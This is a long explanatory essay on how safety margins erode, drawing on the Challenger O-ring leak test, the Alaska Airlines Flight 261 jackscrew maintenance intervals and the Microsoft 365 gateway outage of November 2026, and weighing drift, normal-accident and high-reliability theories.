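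The article suggests that some debt may be impossible to detect in the code alone, because it depends on what the code could be instead. A program written in Python 2 became a debt once Python 3 was preferred, even though its code had not changed. Google's attempt predicted opinions rather than hours of work, so it did not directly test cost. The evidence on cost is no clearer. Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Debate*, say that earlier research is contradictory on whether code measurements can predict maintenance effort.

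A further reason for doubt is that large systems seldom collapse. *Stabilization Without Simplification* (2026), a theoretical paper, separates the expected effort of a change from how much that effort varies, and argues that the variation can fall while the expected effort stays high. A team whose changes reliably take ten days can plan around that, and may have an easier time than a team whose changes usually take two days but occasionally take forty, even if the second team's average is lower. This could explain why developers can complain about a program for fifteen years and still deliver new features on time. Large systems may also seem more stable than they are, because owners abandon the worst ones and researchers then have less chance to study them. Eick and colleagues had heard only anecdotes about systems that nobody could change any further.

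Teams can also reverse some of the damage. Cai and colleagues cite an earlier case study in which developers restructured a program and afterwards needed significantly fewer lines and days to fix bugs and make changes. At Google, the share of engineers who felt at least moderately hindered by technical debt fell substantially after the company introduced courses, tools and a common method for managing it. The fall was the largest shift in five years of the survey, but there was no comparison group. Restructuring is easiest to put off when a product is growing fast, and by the time growth slows, the company may lack the staff to do it. Parnas warned that bringing many diverging versions of a program back to one structure could take several years, during which customers would keep asking for changes.

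## Challenger and Alaska Airlines 261: approved changes that used up a safety margin

The 5ESS went on connecting calls while its code got worse. A machine can also run normally while people use up its safety margin, and then fail all at once. Investigators found signs of this in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, and in the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 on 31 January 2000, which killed all 88 people on board. In both cases, people with the authority to do so had approved the changes that were later blamed.

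### A leak test that made holes

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each shuttle. Workers at the launch site stacked four steel segments to make each booster's motor, with three "field joints" between them. At each joint, the rim of one segment fit into a U-shaped channel on the next, and two rubber O-rings, each 0.28 inches thick, sealed the gap. The primary ring had to hold back the burning gas, and the secondary was a backup. Putty on the inner side shielded both from the heat. The joint that attached the nozzle had a similar arrangement.

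At ignition, the gas was supposed to push on the putty, which would compress the air in front of it and force the primary ring into the gap. This had to happen fast because the same pressure bent the joint open within about 0.6 seconds. Thiokol, which made the motors, had expected the gap to close under pressure, but a 1977 test showed that it opened. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) described these mechanics in 1986 and reported that managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had accepted in 1982 that the secondary ring might not seal once the gap had opened.

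Workers tested the seals of a newly stacked booster by pressurizing the space between the two rings. But the putty could hold this pressure by itself and hide a leaking primary ring. A higher pressure would break through the putty, so the test would pass only if the ring held. Thiokol recommended raising the test pressure, and NASA agreed. The pressure for the field joints rose from 50 pounds per square inch (psi) to 100 in August 1983 and 200 in February 1984. For the nozzle joints, it rose to 100 psi in late 1983 and 200 in 1985.

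This made the test more effective. But air that broke through the putty left blow holes, and at ignition a blow hole could direct a jet of hot gas at one spot on the primary ring. Brian Russell, an engineer at Thiokol, wrote in April 1984 that the higher pressure might increase the damage. He and Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, told the Rogers Commission that they had known about this effect.

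The old test pressure was also dangerous. On a flight in April 1985, the primary ring of a nozzle joint never sealed. Hot gas burned away 0.171 inches of that ring and reached the secondary ring. NASA concluded that putty had hidden the faulty ring during a test at 100 psi, and tested later nozzle joints at 200 psi.

The commission published the share of flights with ring damage at each pressure. It also listed the damage flight by flight, but the list does not quite match the published shares.

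| Joint | Test pressure | Flights | Damage rate as published | Damaged flights in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 50 psi | 7 | 14% | 1 (14%) |
| Field | 100 psi | 2 | 0% | 0 |
| Field | 200 psi | 15 | 56% | 6 (40%) |
| Nozzle | 50 psi | 8 | 12% | 1 (13%) |
| Nozzle | 100 psi | 8 | 56% | 5 (63%) |
| Nozzle | 200 psi | 8 | 88% | 7 (88%) |

### Separating pressure from cold

Cold was a separate danger because a cold ring springs back into shape slowly and may not keep up with a gap that is opening. In a bench test at Thiokol in 1985, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the moving metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

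Before Challenger's last flight, four shuttle flights had launched with joints at 63°F or below, and all four had damaged O-rings in their field joints. Only three of the other twenty flights had such damage. On the night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of only the damaged flights and saw no pattern. The pattern appears only when the undamaged flights are included, since all of those had joints at 66°F or above.

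All four cold flights had also gone through the 200 psi test, so cold accounts for part of the apparent effect of pressure. Among the warm flights alone, field joints had damage on 1 of 9 flights at 50 or 100 psi and on 2 of 11 at 200 psi, a difference that chance could easily produce. Nozzle joints had damage on 1 of 8 warm flights at 50 psi, 2 of 5 at 100 psi and 6 of 7 at 200 psi. The flights are therefore fairly good evidence that the new test led to damage in nozzle joints, but poor evidence that it did so in field joints, the type that failed on Challenger.

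The nozzle figures may also reflect a change of putty, because Thiokol switched to a different manufacturer's product in the summer of 1983, just as the test pressures began to rise. A U.S. House committee found that blow holes had become much more common after the move to 200 psi, but also that the new putty had proved unsatisfactory many times.

The joint that failed on Challenger was at about 28°F. The House committee thought that the leak test could have made a blow hole in the putty near the point of failure. The commission's experiments pointed to a different possibility, that putty with no hole in it held back the gas and the ring came under pressure only after the gap had opened. In one test at 20°F, the delay was 1.9 seconds. Blow holes tend to prevent this delay, so the higher test pressure may have protected the joint against it while exposing the joint to damage through the holes.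 The commission traced the accident to the joint's faulty design, which the leak test could not correct.

### How NASA came to accept the damage

NASA lost more of its margin through its decisions to keep flying. When the shuttle programme began, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. The second flight, in November 1981, left a hole 0.053 inches deep in a primary ring, and nobody raised it at the readiness review for the third flight.

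Rings were damaged again in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and pointed to a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. Based on this margin of about 5%, NASA accepted that some damage would occur on future flights.

In January 1985, after a launch at 53°F, engineers found soot beyond the primary ring of a field joint for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made this more likely and that it might happen again on the next flight, yet called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". Its analysis reached NASA's top-level review as a single chart that did not mention temperature. The chart listed the backup ring as one reason for accepting the risk, two years after NASA had formally stopped relying on that ring.

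Then a nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal block on flying until the problem was resolved or explained, but waived it for the next six flights. Before the seventh, Challenger's, somebody wrongly marked the problem as closed in NASA's tracking system, so the constraint did not come up at the review.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, the engineers repeatedly found unexpected damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. Each conclusion then became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan argued that managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, which contributed to the problem by making each of these decisions a precedent. She rejected the popular explanation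 that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

The commission was harsher, finding that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risk apparently because they had "got away with it last time". The physicist Richard Feynman, one of its members, compared their reasoning to Russian roulette. Vaughan's version accounts better for the calculations, because people who were simply gambling would not need to work out a maximum depth of damage and test a ring against it.

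Normalization describes the official decisions about the damage better than it describes what some engineers believed. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote in 1977 that leaving the joint's design unchanged was "unacceptable". Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his vice-president in July 1985 that a field joint could fail in the same way as the nozzle joint and kill the crew. His colleague Robert Ebeling thought the company should stop shipping motors, but testified that he had said so "not to the right people".

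The astronaut Sally Ride, another member of the commission, questioned the weakest step in the official reasoning. She asked Mulloy why anyone should trust the prediction for the field joint when the similar prediction for the nozzle joint had turned out to be so wrong. Mulloy answered that the calculation assumed a primary ring that sealed, and that the 200 psi test ensured this. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall had told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying as long as every joint passed that test, which was known to make blow holes.

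### The jackscrew and its two maintenance tasks

Flight 261 was an MD-83, an airliner whose horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on its tail, tilts to keep the plane level. An electric motor turns a long steel screw through a bronze nut, which moves the front edge of the stabiliser up or down. The nut is softer than the screw, so its threads gradually wear away, and no other part does their job if they fail.

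Mechanics guarded against this in two ways. They greased the screw and nut to slow the wear, and at longer intervals they measured the play between the two and replaced the assembly if the play exceeded 0.040 inches. By the time the screw jammed on Flight 261, about 90% of the thickness of the nut's threads had worn away. The screw then broke free, and the plane eventually dived into the Pacific off California.

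Alaska Airlines had changed both intervals several times. The history below comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supervises airlines' maintenance. Airlines group maintenance tasks into packages called A, B and C checks, of which the C check is the least frequent and most thorough. Where the airline set a limit in months, the hours given are the NTSB's estimates, based on how much the planes were flying.

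| Task | Date | Interval in flight hours | Change | Reason and approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greasing | March 1985 | 700 | – | Every second B check |
| Greasing | March 1987 | 500 | −29% | B checks became rarer, but each now included greasing |
| Greasing | July 1988 | 1,000 | +100% | Airline abolished B checks and moved the task to every eighth A check; NTSB could not establish the justification |
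| Greasing | February 1991 | 1,200 | +20% | Longer gap between A checks; justification not established |
| Greasing | December 1994 | 1,600 | +33% | Longer gap between A checks; justification not established |
| Greasing | July 1996 | About 2,550 (8 months) | +59% | Airline cited the manufacturer's new interval of 3,600 hours; FAA inspector accepted it |
| Wear check | March 1985 | 5,000 | – | Every second C check; part of the programme that the FAA first approved |
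| Wear check | By July 1988 | About 6,400 (26 months) | +28% | Longer gap between C checks; FAA approval required, but no record of the justification |
| Wear check | April 1996 | About 9,550 (30 months) | +49% | Longer gap between C checks, based on the records of five planes; FAA approved it |

No single step more than doubled an interval, but by 1996 the gap between greasings was 5.1 times as long as in 1987. The gap between wear checks had grown by 91% since 1985. (The NTSB gives this increase as "almost 200 percent", but its own hours show that the interval rose to 191% of its original length.)

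For most of these steps, the local check covered a whole package of tasks. Before extending the C check in 1996, the airline reviewed the faults that mechanics had found on five planes. It judged two other greasing tasks unsuitable for a longer interval and kept them at shorter ones. The jackscrew had no significant history of faults, so the airline extended the interval for its wear check along with the rest of the package. Nobody asked separately how much a nut might wear in the extra 3,000 hours or so.

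The manufacturer had also lengthened its recommended greasing interval. A 1964 document for the DC-9, the MD-83's predecessor, specified greasing every 300 to 350 hours. Later guidance recommended 600 to 900 hours, and in 1996 the recommendation became 3,600 hours, a change the company's design engineers neither proposed nor knew about. Alaska's interval of 2,550 hours looked cautious compared with the 1996 recommendation, but it was more than seven times the 1964 interval.

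Alaska Airlines set limits for these two tasks only in months, although wear depends on how much a plane flies. Whenever its planes became busier, the intervals grew further in flight hours without anyone deciding to extend them. Alaska was the only US carrier without a flight-hour limit for these tasks.

The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reported the board's finding that the FAA had repeatedly allowed longer maintenance intervals without good reason. Carol Carmody, the board's acting chairwoman, said the agency had "failed miserably".

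### How the two extensions combined

Mechanics last measured wear in the plane's jackscrew in September 1997. The first reading was 0.040 inches, at the limit, and an inspector planned to have the part replaced. Three days later another shift took five readings of 0.033 inches and returned the plane to service. The next check was due in March 2000, two months after the crash.

New nuts normally wear by about 0.001 inches per 1,000 hours. At that rate, the play in this one would have reached only about 0.043 inches by the next check. The NTSB estimated that it actually wore by an average of 0.012 inches per 1,000 hours and that the threads sheared at about 0.133 inches. If the rate was constant, which the NTSB had no reason to assume, the play would have been 0.093 inches after 5,000 hours, the 1985 interval. It would have been 0.119 inches after 7,200 hours, the manufacturer's longest recommended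 interval, and 0.148 inches after 9,550 hours. A check at 5,000 or 7,200 hours would have come before the threads sheared.

The nut wore so quickly because it had no effective lubrication. The mechanic responsible for the last greasing said the job took about an hour, while Boeing, which by then owned the manufacturer, estimated 4.5 hours of work. According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, dry residue had plugged the passage that carried grease to the threads. The NTSB attributed the excessive wear to insufficient lubrication and listed both extensions, and the FAA's approval of them, as contributing factors.

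A longer greasing interval makes each botched job more serious. Suppose grease lasts for exactly one interval and a mechanic misses one greasing. The screw then runs dry for 500 hours under the 1987 schedule and 2,550 hours under the 1996 schedule. In laboratory tests, dry metal wore roughly ten times as fast, so the missed job would add about 0.005 inches of wear in the first case and 0.026 inches in the second. The longer gap between wear checks also gave mechanics fewer chances to notice the wear. Each extension relied on the other safeguard working.

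### Rasmussen, Snook and Dekker

Perrow's normal accidents can happen without a slow decline beforehand, though high-reliability researchers think good organisation can largely prevent them. Theories of drift are attempts to explain how such a decline happens even when nobody wants it.

Besides the boundary of safe operation, Rasmussen's 1997 model has two others, bankruptcy and a workload that staff won't tolerate. Managers try to avoid the first and workers the second, which pushes their work towards the boundary of safe operation. Rasmussen predicted that safety campaigns would help only while someone kept pushing them, and thought it better to make that boundary visible to the people near it.

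Alaska's record fits this model fairly well, since six of the seven changes to the two intervals made them longer. The shuttle's leak test fits it badly, because NASA and Thiokol used up margin for the sake of safety. They raised the test pressure to verify a seal, which saved neither money nor effort.

Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, proposed a different mechanism in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He studied a 1994 incident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The helicopter crews and fighter pilots had come to follow different practices for radio frequencies and identification codes. Snook called this practical drift, meaning that what people do slowly departs from written procedures. It causes little trouble while groups work separately. He predicted accidents when groups suddenly depend on one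 another and each assumes the others still follow the rules.

This describes the jackscrew better than Rasmussen's model does. A planner who extends the greasing interval relies on mechanics to do the full job each time, but a mechanic used to doing a quick version has no reason to know that the longer interval makes each greasing matter more.

In *Drift into Failure* (2011), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker uses Flight 261 as a leading example. He argues that competition and scarce resources lead to a series of small steps, each of which looks acceptable because people compare it with the one before. Regulators and other protective bodies take part by approving the steps. In his view, an investigator who looks for a broken part or a reckless person will often miss the cause, because ordinary people doing ordinary work produced the accident. Alaska's longer maintenance intervals support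 his point about small steps and regulators. The plugged grease passage fits his account less well, because it was a broken part and proper greasing would probably have prevented the crash even with the longer intervals.

### The hindsight objection

Once an accident has happened, almost any earlier change can look like a step towards it. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people judge a story's ending to have been more likely if they already know it. Investigators always know that the accident happened, so the same bias may affect how they judge earlier changes.

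The NTSB ruled out Alaska's 1997 switch to a different jackscrew grease as a cause of the Flight 261 crash, although the change looked like a clear case of drift. The internal form lacked required signatures, the manufacturer had not finished testing the grease, and the airline could not later explain how the change had gone through. But in laboratory tests, metal wore more slowly with the new grease than with the old one.

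The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) reported on inspections of similar planes across the country after the crash. Alaska, which greased its jackscrews about every 2,500 hours, had reportable problems on 6 of its 34 planes. US Airways greased at the same interval and had none on its 62 planes. Most of Alaska's planes had no excessive wear either. If US Airways had lost a plane for some other maintenance reason, investigators could have given the same account of its greasing intervals.

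People who study only accidents will find drift nearly everywhere, because all organisations constantly make small adaptations, including those that never have an accident. Most of these adaptations do no harm, and many are improvements. If a crash is taken as evidence that an airline had drifted too far, and years without a crash as evidence only that it has not reached the boundary yet, then no outcome can refute the theory of drift.

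One reply is that Rasmussen's theory predicts the direction of change, which anyone can check before an accident. If pressure to reduce costs and effort pushes steadily towards danger, most changes should reduce the safety margin, and a record of changes in both directions would count against the theory. But a sensible airline's records would show the same run of extensions as a drifting airline's, because it starts with short maintenance intervals on a new type of plane and lengthens them as evidence of reliability comes in.

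A better way to tell them apart is to ask whether the evidence for each change was relevant to the margin the change used up. Five planes with few reported faults provided little evidence of how fast a badly greased nut could wear. Likewise, the calculation behind the shuttle flights covered only rings that sealed. Reviewers could have found both gaps at the time. This test assesses the quality of a decision, but it cannot predict how many bad decisions will end in a crash.

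### Measuring the margin in advance

The shuttle's records allow a rough test of what people could have known before the launch. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used only data from earlier flights to estimate that a launch at 31°F carried at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic failure in a field joint, and that waiting for 60°F would have cut this to about 2%. But they did the work after the accident, when everyone knew to study the O-rings and temperature. An analyst in 1985 would have had hundreds of other parts to consider as well.

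Some airlines measure everyday departures from procedure directly. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, a method developed at the University of Texas in the 1990s, trained observers ride in the cockpit on normal flights and record the crew's errors and how the crew handles them. Most flights contain at least one error, and nearly all land without trouble. The audits give an airline a baseline that does not depend on accidents, and they could reveal a practice that is spreading. It is much harder to establish whether they can identify the airline closest to a crash, because crashes are too rare to provide a comparison.

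A particular margin is easier to measure than drift in general. Before July 2000, airlines did not have to record jackscrew measurements that were within the limit, so a nut could wear at several times the normal rate for years without anyone seeing a trend. After the crash, the NTSB recommended that airlines keep every reading permanently, calculate each plane's rate of wear and investigate unusual rates. It also wanted mechanics to have at least two chances to detect excessive wear before it became dangerous, in case they missed a check or did it wrong. The NTSB's study had found that readings could be off by as much as 0.030 inches, far more than the difference between 0.040 and 0.033 that kept the plane in service.

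The FAA had by then ordered a wear check every 2,000 hours, and the NTSB tested that interval against the worst case it knew of, a Hawaiian Airlines DC-9 whose jackscrew nut wore by about 0.015 inches per 1,000 hours because abrasive grit had got into the jackscrew. At that rate, a nut that started just inside the wear limit would reach 0.069 inches by the next check. If mechanics missed that check, wear would reach 0.099 inches by the one after, which is more than the 0.093 inches or so at which the threads begin to give way.

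## The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026: a faulty fix and three ordinary conditions

The jackscrew on Flight 261 wore away over more than two years, so regular measurements could have shown the margin shrinking. A margin can also disappear within hours when ordinary conditions coincide and expose a latent fault. This happened on 12 November 2026 to Microsoft 365, a package of online office services with millions of users. Most customers could not open their mailboxes in Exchange Online, the package's email service. Teams, SharePoint and Copilot also had problems, mostly in the parts that rely on Exchange.

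365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* reports that the outage began at 16:20 UTC and its impact ended at 16:10 the next day, 23 hours and 50 minutes later. Some customers recovered sooner; Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, describes email returning after nearly 18 hours. Microsoft ruled out AI involvement.

### A fix that passed its load tests

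Connections to Exchange Online go through gateway servers, which send each request on to the right place. In its preliminary report, dated 15 November, Microsoft traced the outage to a Windows fix it had made for these servers in July. The fix passed its load tests and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

The defect caused lock contention. A lock lets only one processor core at a time use a piece of shared data, while the others wait. Suppose, for illustration, that each request takes a thousandth of a second of a core's time and holds the lock for a twentieth of that. The lock can then admit at most 20,000 requests a second, however many cores the server has. A test machine with 8 cores can process only 8,000 requests a second, so it never reaches the limit. A newer machine with 32 cores could process 32,000 if the lock did not limit it, so under heavy load many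 of its requests would have to wait for the lock.

On Microsoft's gateway servers, the contention used up processor time and memory until the machines stopped responding. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the load tests had focused on weaker hardware with fewer cores. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Office Watch, 2026) adds that the test traffic differed from the real traffic. The local check was therefore right to measure behaviour under load, but it did so on machines where the fault was unlikely to appear.

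The final version of Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (20 November 2026) still attributes the outage to a latent defect in Windows. According to the report, the defect was specific to a configuration used by Exchange Online and absent from the standard version of Windows. This is consistent with a fix made only for the gateway.

Microsoft changed its explanation for the missing servers. The preliminary report said that an unrelated fault the previous day had taken nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service, but the final report attributes the reduced capacity to planned maintenance. Operators can often postpone maintenance when other conditions are unfavourable, but they can't choose when a fault occurs.

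### How three ordinary conditions combined

Reduced capacity was the first of three conditions that Microsoft named. The second was extra traffic from Teams, its chat and meeting service. An automatic system had moved this traffic to the Exchange gateways about 15 hours before the outage, which Office Watch calls a routine move. The third was the daily peak in North America. At 16:20 UTC it was 11:20 a.m. in New York and 8:20 a.m. in Los Angeles.

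Microsoft says these conditions together were within normal operating limits and would not have caused a disruption without the defect. The first two had overlapped for about 15 hours before the servers began to fail.

If a share *f* of the servers is out of service and total traffic stays the same, each remaining server carries 1/(1 − *f*) times its former load, or 1.16 times with 14% of servers out. The other two conditions multiply this small increase.

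Suppose each gateway server normally carries 100 units of load and freezes above 150, Teams adds 20% to the traffic, and the peak adds another 10%. These figures are invented, apart from the 14%. Any two of the three conditions leave each server with at most 140 units, which it can handle. All three together give 100 × 1.2 × 1.1 / 0.86, or about 153 units. Testing each condition alone, or even every pair, would have shown no failure.

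In the real outage, when a gateway server stopped responding, the system automatically moved its traffic to servers that were still working. This is a sensible response to an isolated failure, because users barely notice the failure. But the other servers had the same defect, and the extra traffic pushed them towards the same limit. In the example, when the first server freezes, the load on each of the other 85 servers rises to 155 units. When only 50 servers are left, each carries 264 units. Once the load per server is over the limit, every failure makes the next one more likely, so the failures don't stop on their own.

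More than 80% of Microsoft's gateway servers stopped responding in under two hours. With 80% gone, each remaining server would have to carry five times its normal load, even without the Teams traffic or the peak. The gateway's barriers that should have kept a failure in one region from spreading to others also did not work, and the preliminary report did not explain why.

Refusing some of the traffic might have been safer than moving it. In the example, the 86 working servers can carry 12,900 units and demand is 13,200, so turning away a little over 2% of requests would have kept all 86 running. Microsoft has not published the figures needed to make the same calculation for the real gateway, where demand also varied from server to server.

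### Why the overload outlasted its trigger

At 07:20 UTC on 13 November (2:20 a.m. in New York), the gateway was still failing, though the North American peak had long passed. Whenever engineers restarted a server, waiting traffic overwhelmed it again.

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues described this type of breakdown in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A metastable failure continues after its trigger has gone, because a feedback loop keeps the system overloaded. Before the trigger, the system is in what they call a vulnerable state. It works normally, but a large enough disturbance can push it into a state from which it won't recover unaided. Operators often choose to run systems in the vulnerable state because it is more efficient than paying for spare capacity that sits idle most of the time.

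The loop often comes from a mechanism added to make the system more reliable or efficient, such as the layered retries in the online shop. At Microsoft, redistribution spread the failure and the traffic backlog helped sustain it.

The invented gateway shows why waiting for a quieter hour may not help. After the peak, total demand falls from 13,200 units to 12,000. If the 86 servers had never failed, each would now carry about 140 units, below its limit. But if all of them have frozen and engineers restart ten, each of those ten receives 1,200 units, eight times what it can handle, and they freeze before the next ten are ready. The engineers would have to restart at least 80 at once or block most of the traffic until enough servers were running. The same machines with the same traffic can be either healthy or stuck, depending on what happened earlier.

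Bronson and colleagues argued that the feedback loop is the root cause of a metastable failure, since many different triggers can start it. Microsoft named the latent defect as the root cause. Both explanations have some merit here. Without the defect, the servers could apparently have handled the load, and with better limits on redistribution, the first frozen servers might have caused a much smaller outage. A company that removed only the defect would still be exposed to the next fault that lowers its servers' limits.

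*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) attributed at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to this mechanism.

### Why rollback failed, and what Microsoft plans to change

Microsoft usually has several ways to undo a bad change. Engineers can return to the previous version (a rollback) or turn off the new code with a switch called a feature flag. They can also release a change to a small group first, which Microsoft calls flighting, and stop there if problems appear. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president quoted by Constantin, said that none of these could quickly reverse a change made several months earlier.

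These tools work best when the most recent change caused the problem. The July fix was not an obvious cause after more than three months of normal running, and going back to the July version of the whole system would presumably have undone later changes too. The engineers had to write a new update that returned the affected Windows code to its earlier behaviour. They began to release it at 07:20 UTC, 15 hours after the outage started, and brought servers back in batches, beginning with Asia Pacific and then Europe. Webmail was back to normal worldwide at 14:17 UTC.

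The months of trouble-free service had also been weaker evidence than they seemed. They showed that the fix worked under the conditions that had occurred since July, but they provided little evidence of how it would work under a combination of conditions that had not yet occurred at the gateway.

Microsoft plans to split the gateway into separate pools for different services by the first quarter of 2027, so that trouble in one does not affect the others. Jornal 24 Horas' *Apagão da Microsoft* (2026) also lists plans for extra server capacity and better diagnostics for changes to Windows. Some of the planned work has no date yet.

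Separate pools would stop a surge of Teams traffic from overloading Exchange, but they can require more capacity in total. If Exchange peaks at 7,000 units and Teams at 5,000, but at different hours, their combined load may never exceed 10,000. A shared gateway then needs capacity for only 10,000 units, while separate ones need 12,000. Separate pools also can't share spare servers when one of them is in trouble. It therefore makes sense to add capacity when separating the pools, although spare capacity tends to shrink as traffic grows unless somebody protects it.

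### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, had a much shorter outage because its engineers could reverse the change that triggered it. According to the company's report, *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (2025), the failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served.

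The trouble began when Cloudflare tried to protect customers from a serious vulnerability that researchers had just disclosed in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall examines incoming requests for signs of attack, and engineers wanted it to hold up to 1 megabyte of each request in memory instead of 128 kilobytes. They released this change gradually, as a precaution.

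During the release, they noticed that an internal testing tool did not support the larger size. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic and nobody needed it at the time, so they turned it off through a different system, which sends new settings to all of Cloudflare's servers within seconds.

Turning off the tool meant skipping a firewall rule that called another set of rules. In Cloudflare's older software, one piece of code skipped the rule correctly, but a later piece still tried to read a result that didn't exist. The software failed, and visitors got an error page. The mistake had been in the code for years, but Cloudflare had never used this method to disable a rule of that kind. Its newer software, written in a language that prevents this type of mistake, was unaffected.

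Both companies therefore had a fault that ordinary operation had not exposed. At Cloudflare, a command issued minutes earlier had exposed the fault, and reversing that command ended the outage even though the faulty code remained. Microsoft had no single recent command to reverse. It could wait for the peak to pass, but by then the overload was sustaining itself.

A gradual release would probably have limited Cloudflare's outage to a small share of its servers. The company had begun to make its global settings safer after a larger outage on 18 November, but it had not finished. Its engineers had gradually released the change that looked risky, but they used the faster global settings for the one that looked harmless.

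### Was the Microsoft outage a normal accident?

Perrow developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he classified systems by two properties. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in unfamiliar or unplanned ways that operators can't see or can't immediately understand. Tight coupling means one event follows another quickly, with little slack and few alternative ways to get the job done.

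Perrow rated nuclear plants as both highly complex and tightly coupled. Dams are tightly coupled but fairly simple. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, because a mistake in one department rarely forces an immediate response in another. Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal" because he thought they were inevitable, even if rare.

He also thought managers of these systems face contradictory demands. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires fast, centrally planned responses. Adding safety devices may not solve this, since each device adds new interactions.

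Much of the Microsoft outage fits the theory. Exchange and Teams looked like separate services but shared a gateway when traffic moved between them. The redistribution mechanism, a safety device, spread the failure from server to server. According to Office Watch, Exchange Online can't switch to a different gateway "for scale reasons", so traffic had no other route when this one failed.

The outage also had effects that Microsoft's engineers could hardly have foreseen. *Microsoft’s Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a report by the German broadcaster WDR about the Phantasialand resort in Brühl. An automatic system there, which Microsoft's software did not control, put too much chlorine into a pool, and the email that should have warned staff did not arrive. Fifteen guests were reportedly injured, and four went to hospital.

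Other features of the outage fit Perrow's theory less well. His normal accidents require several failures to interact unexpectedly. In Microsoft's final account, the only defect coincided with maintenance, a routine transfer and a busy morning. Overload was also already known to spread this way. Google's chapter on cascading failures had described how traffic from failed servers can bring down the rest. Perrow would have called an accident that follows an anticipated path a "component failure accident", even if it did great damage.

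Not every part of the system was tightly coupled, either. Email can wait, unlike the cooling of a reactor. Microsoft extended the time for delivery attempts from 24 to 48 hours, and all queued business email eventually arrived. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) reports that some messages to personal mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days did expire and their senders received notices. The queue gave Microsoft a day to recover without losing most of the mail, but it did not help someone who needed a warning about chlorine immediately.

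Cloudflare's outage is a mixed case too. The link between an unused testing tool and customers' websites was hidden, as we would expect from Perrow's theory, and the settings system was very tightly coupled. But a single coding mistake and a single command were enough to cause the failure.

### Hopkins, Leveson and the high-reliability researchers

In *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that normal accident theory covers only a small class of accidents and defines its two main concepts poorly. The Microsoft case illustrates the second problem. An analyst could call Exchange tightly coupled because traffic moved automatically between servers, or loosely coupled because messages could wait for two days. Without an agreed way to measure coupling, analysts can too easily choose the description that suits the outcome.

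Hopkins went further in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001) and disputed Perrow's main example. In 1977, a similar valve had stuck open at another American plant, Davis-Besse, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors had recognised the danger, but their warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. Hopkins therefore blamed poor management more than the nature of the technology. A similar criticism of Microsoft is that it should have tested the gateway fix on the hardware that would run it. This gap is more obvious in hindsight than it was in July, but testing on realistic hardware is ordinary good practice and did not require foreseeing the events of November.

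Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, also challenged Perrow's pessimism. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents. Their cases included air traffic control, a nuclear plant and the flight decks of US Navy aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how carrier crews train continually, check one another's work and keep backups for important tasks.

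These organisations also seemed to escape Perrow's dilemma about control. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, La Porte and Consolini (1991) reported that they follow a strict hierarchy in routine periods, but let the people with the most relevant expertise lead when the pace rises. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor is expected to stop flight operations if they see a danger. An organisation run this way would probably have rehearsed a restart with most of its gateway servers down. Microsoft said its automated recovery was not designed for such a broad failure.

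The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of US nuclear weapons. That record should have favoured high-reliability theory, because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. But Sagan found a series of close calls, some of them caused by safety systems. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, set off a sabotage alarm after mistaking a bear climbing a fence for an intruder. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the wrong alarm sound, and pilots were heading for nuclear-armed fighters when an officer stopped them. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, though the absence of any accidental nuclear explosion is some evidence for high-reliability theory.

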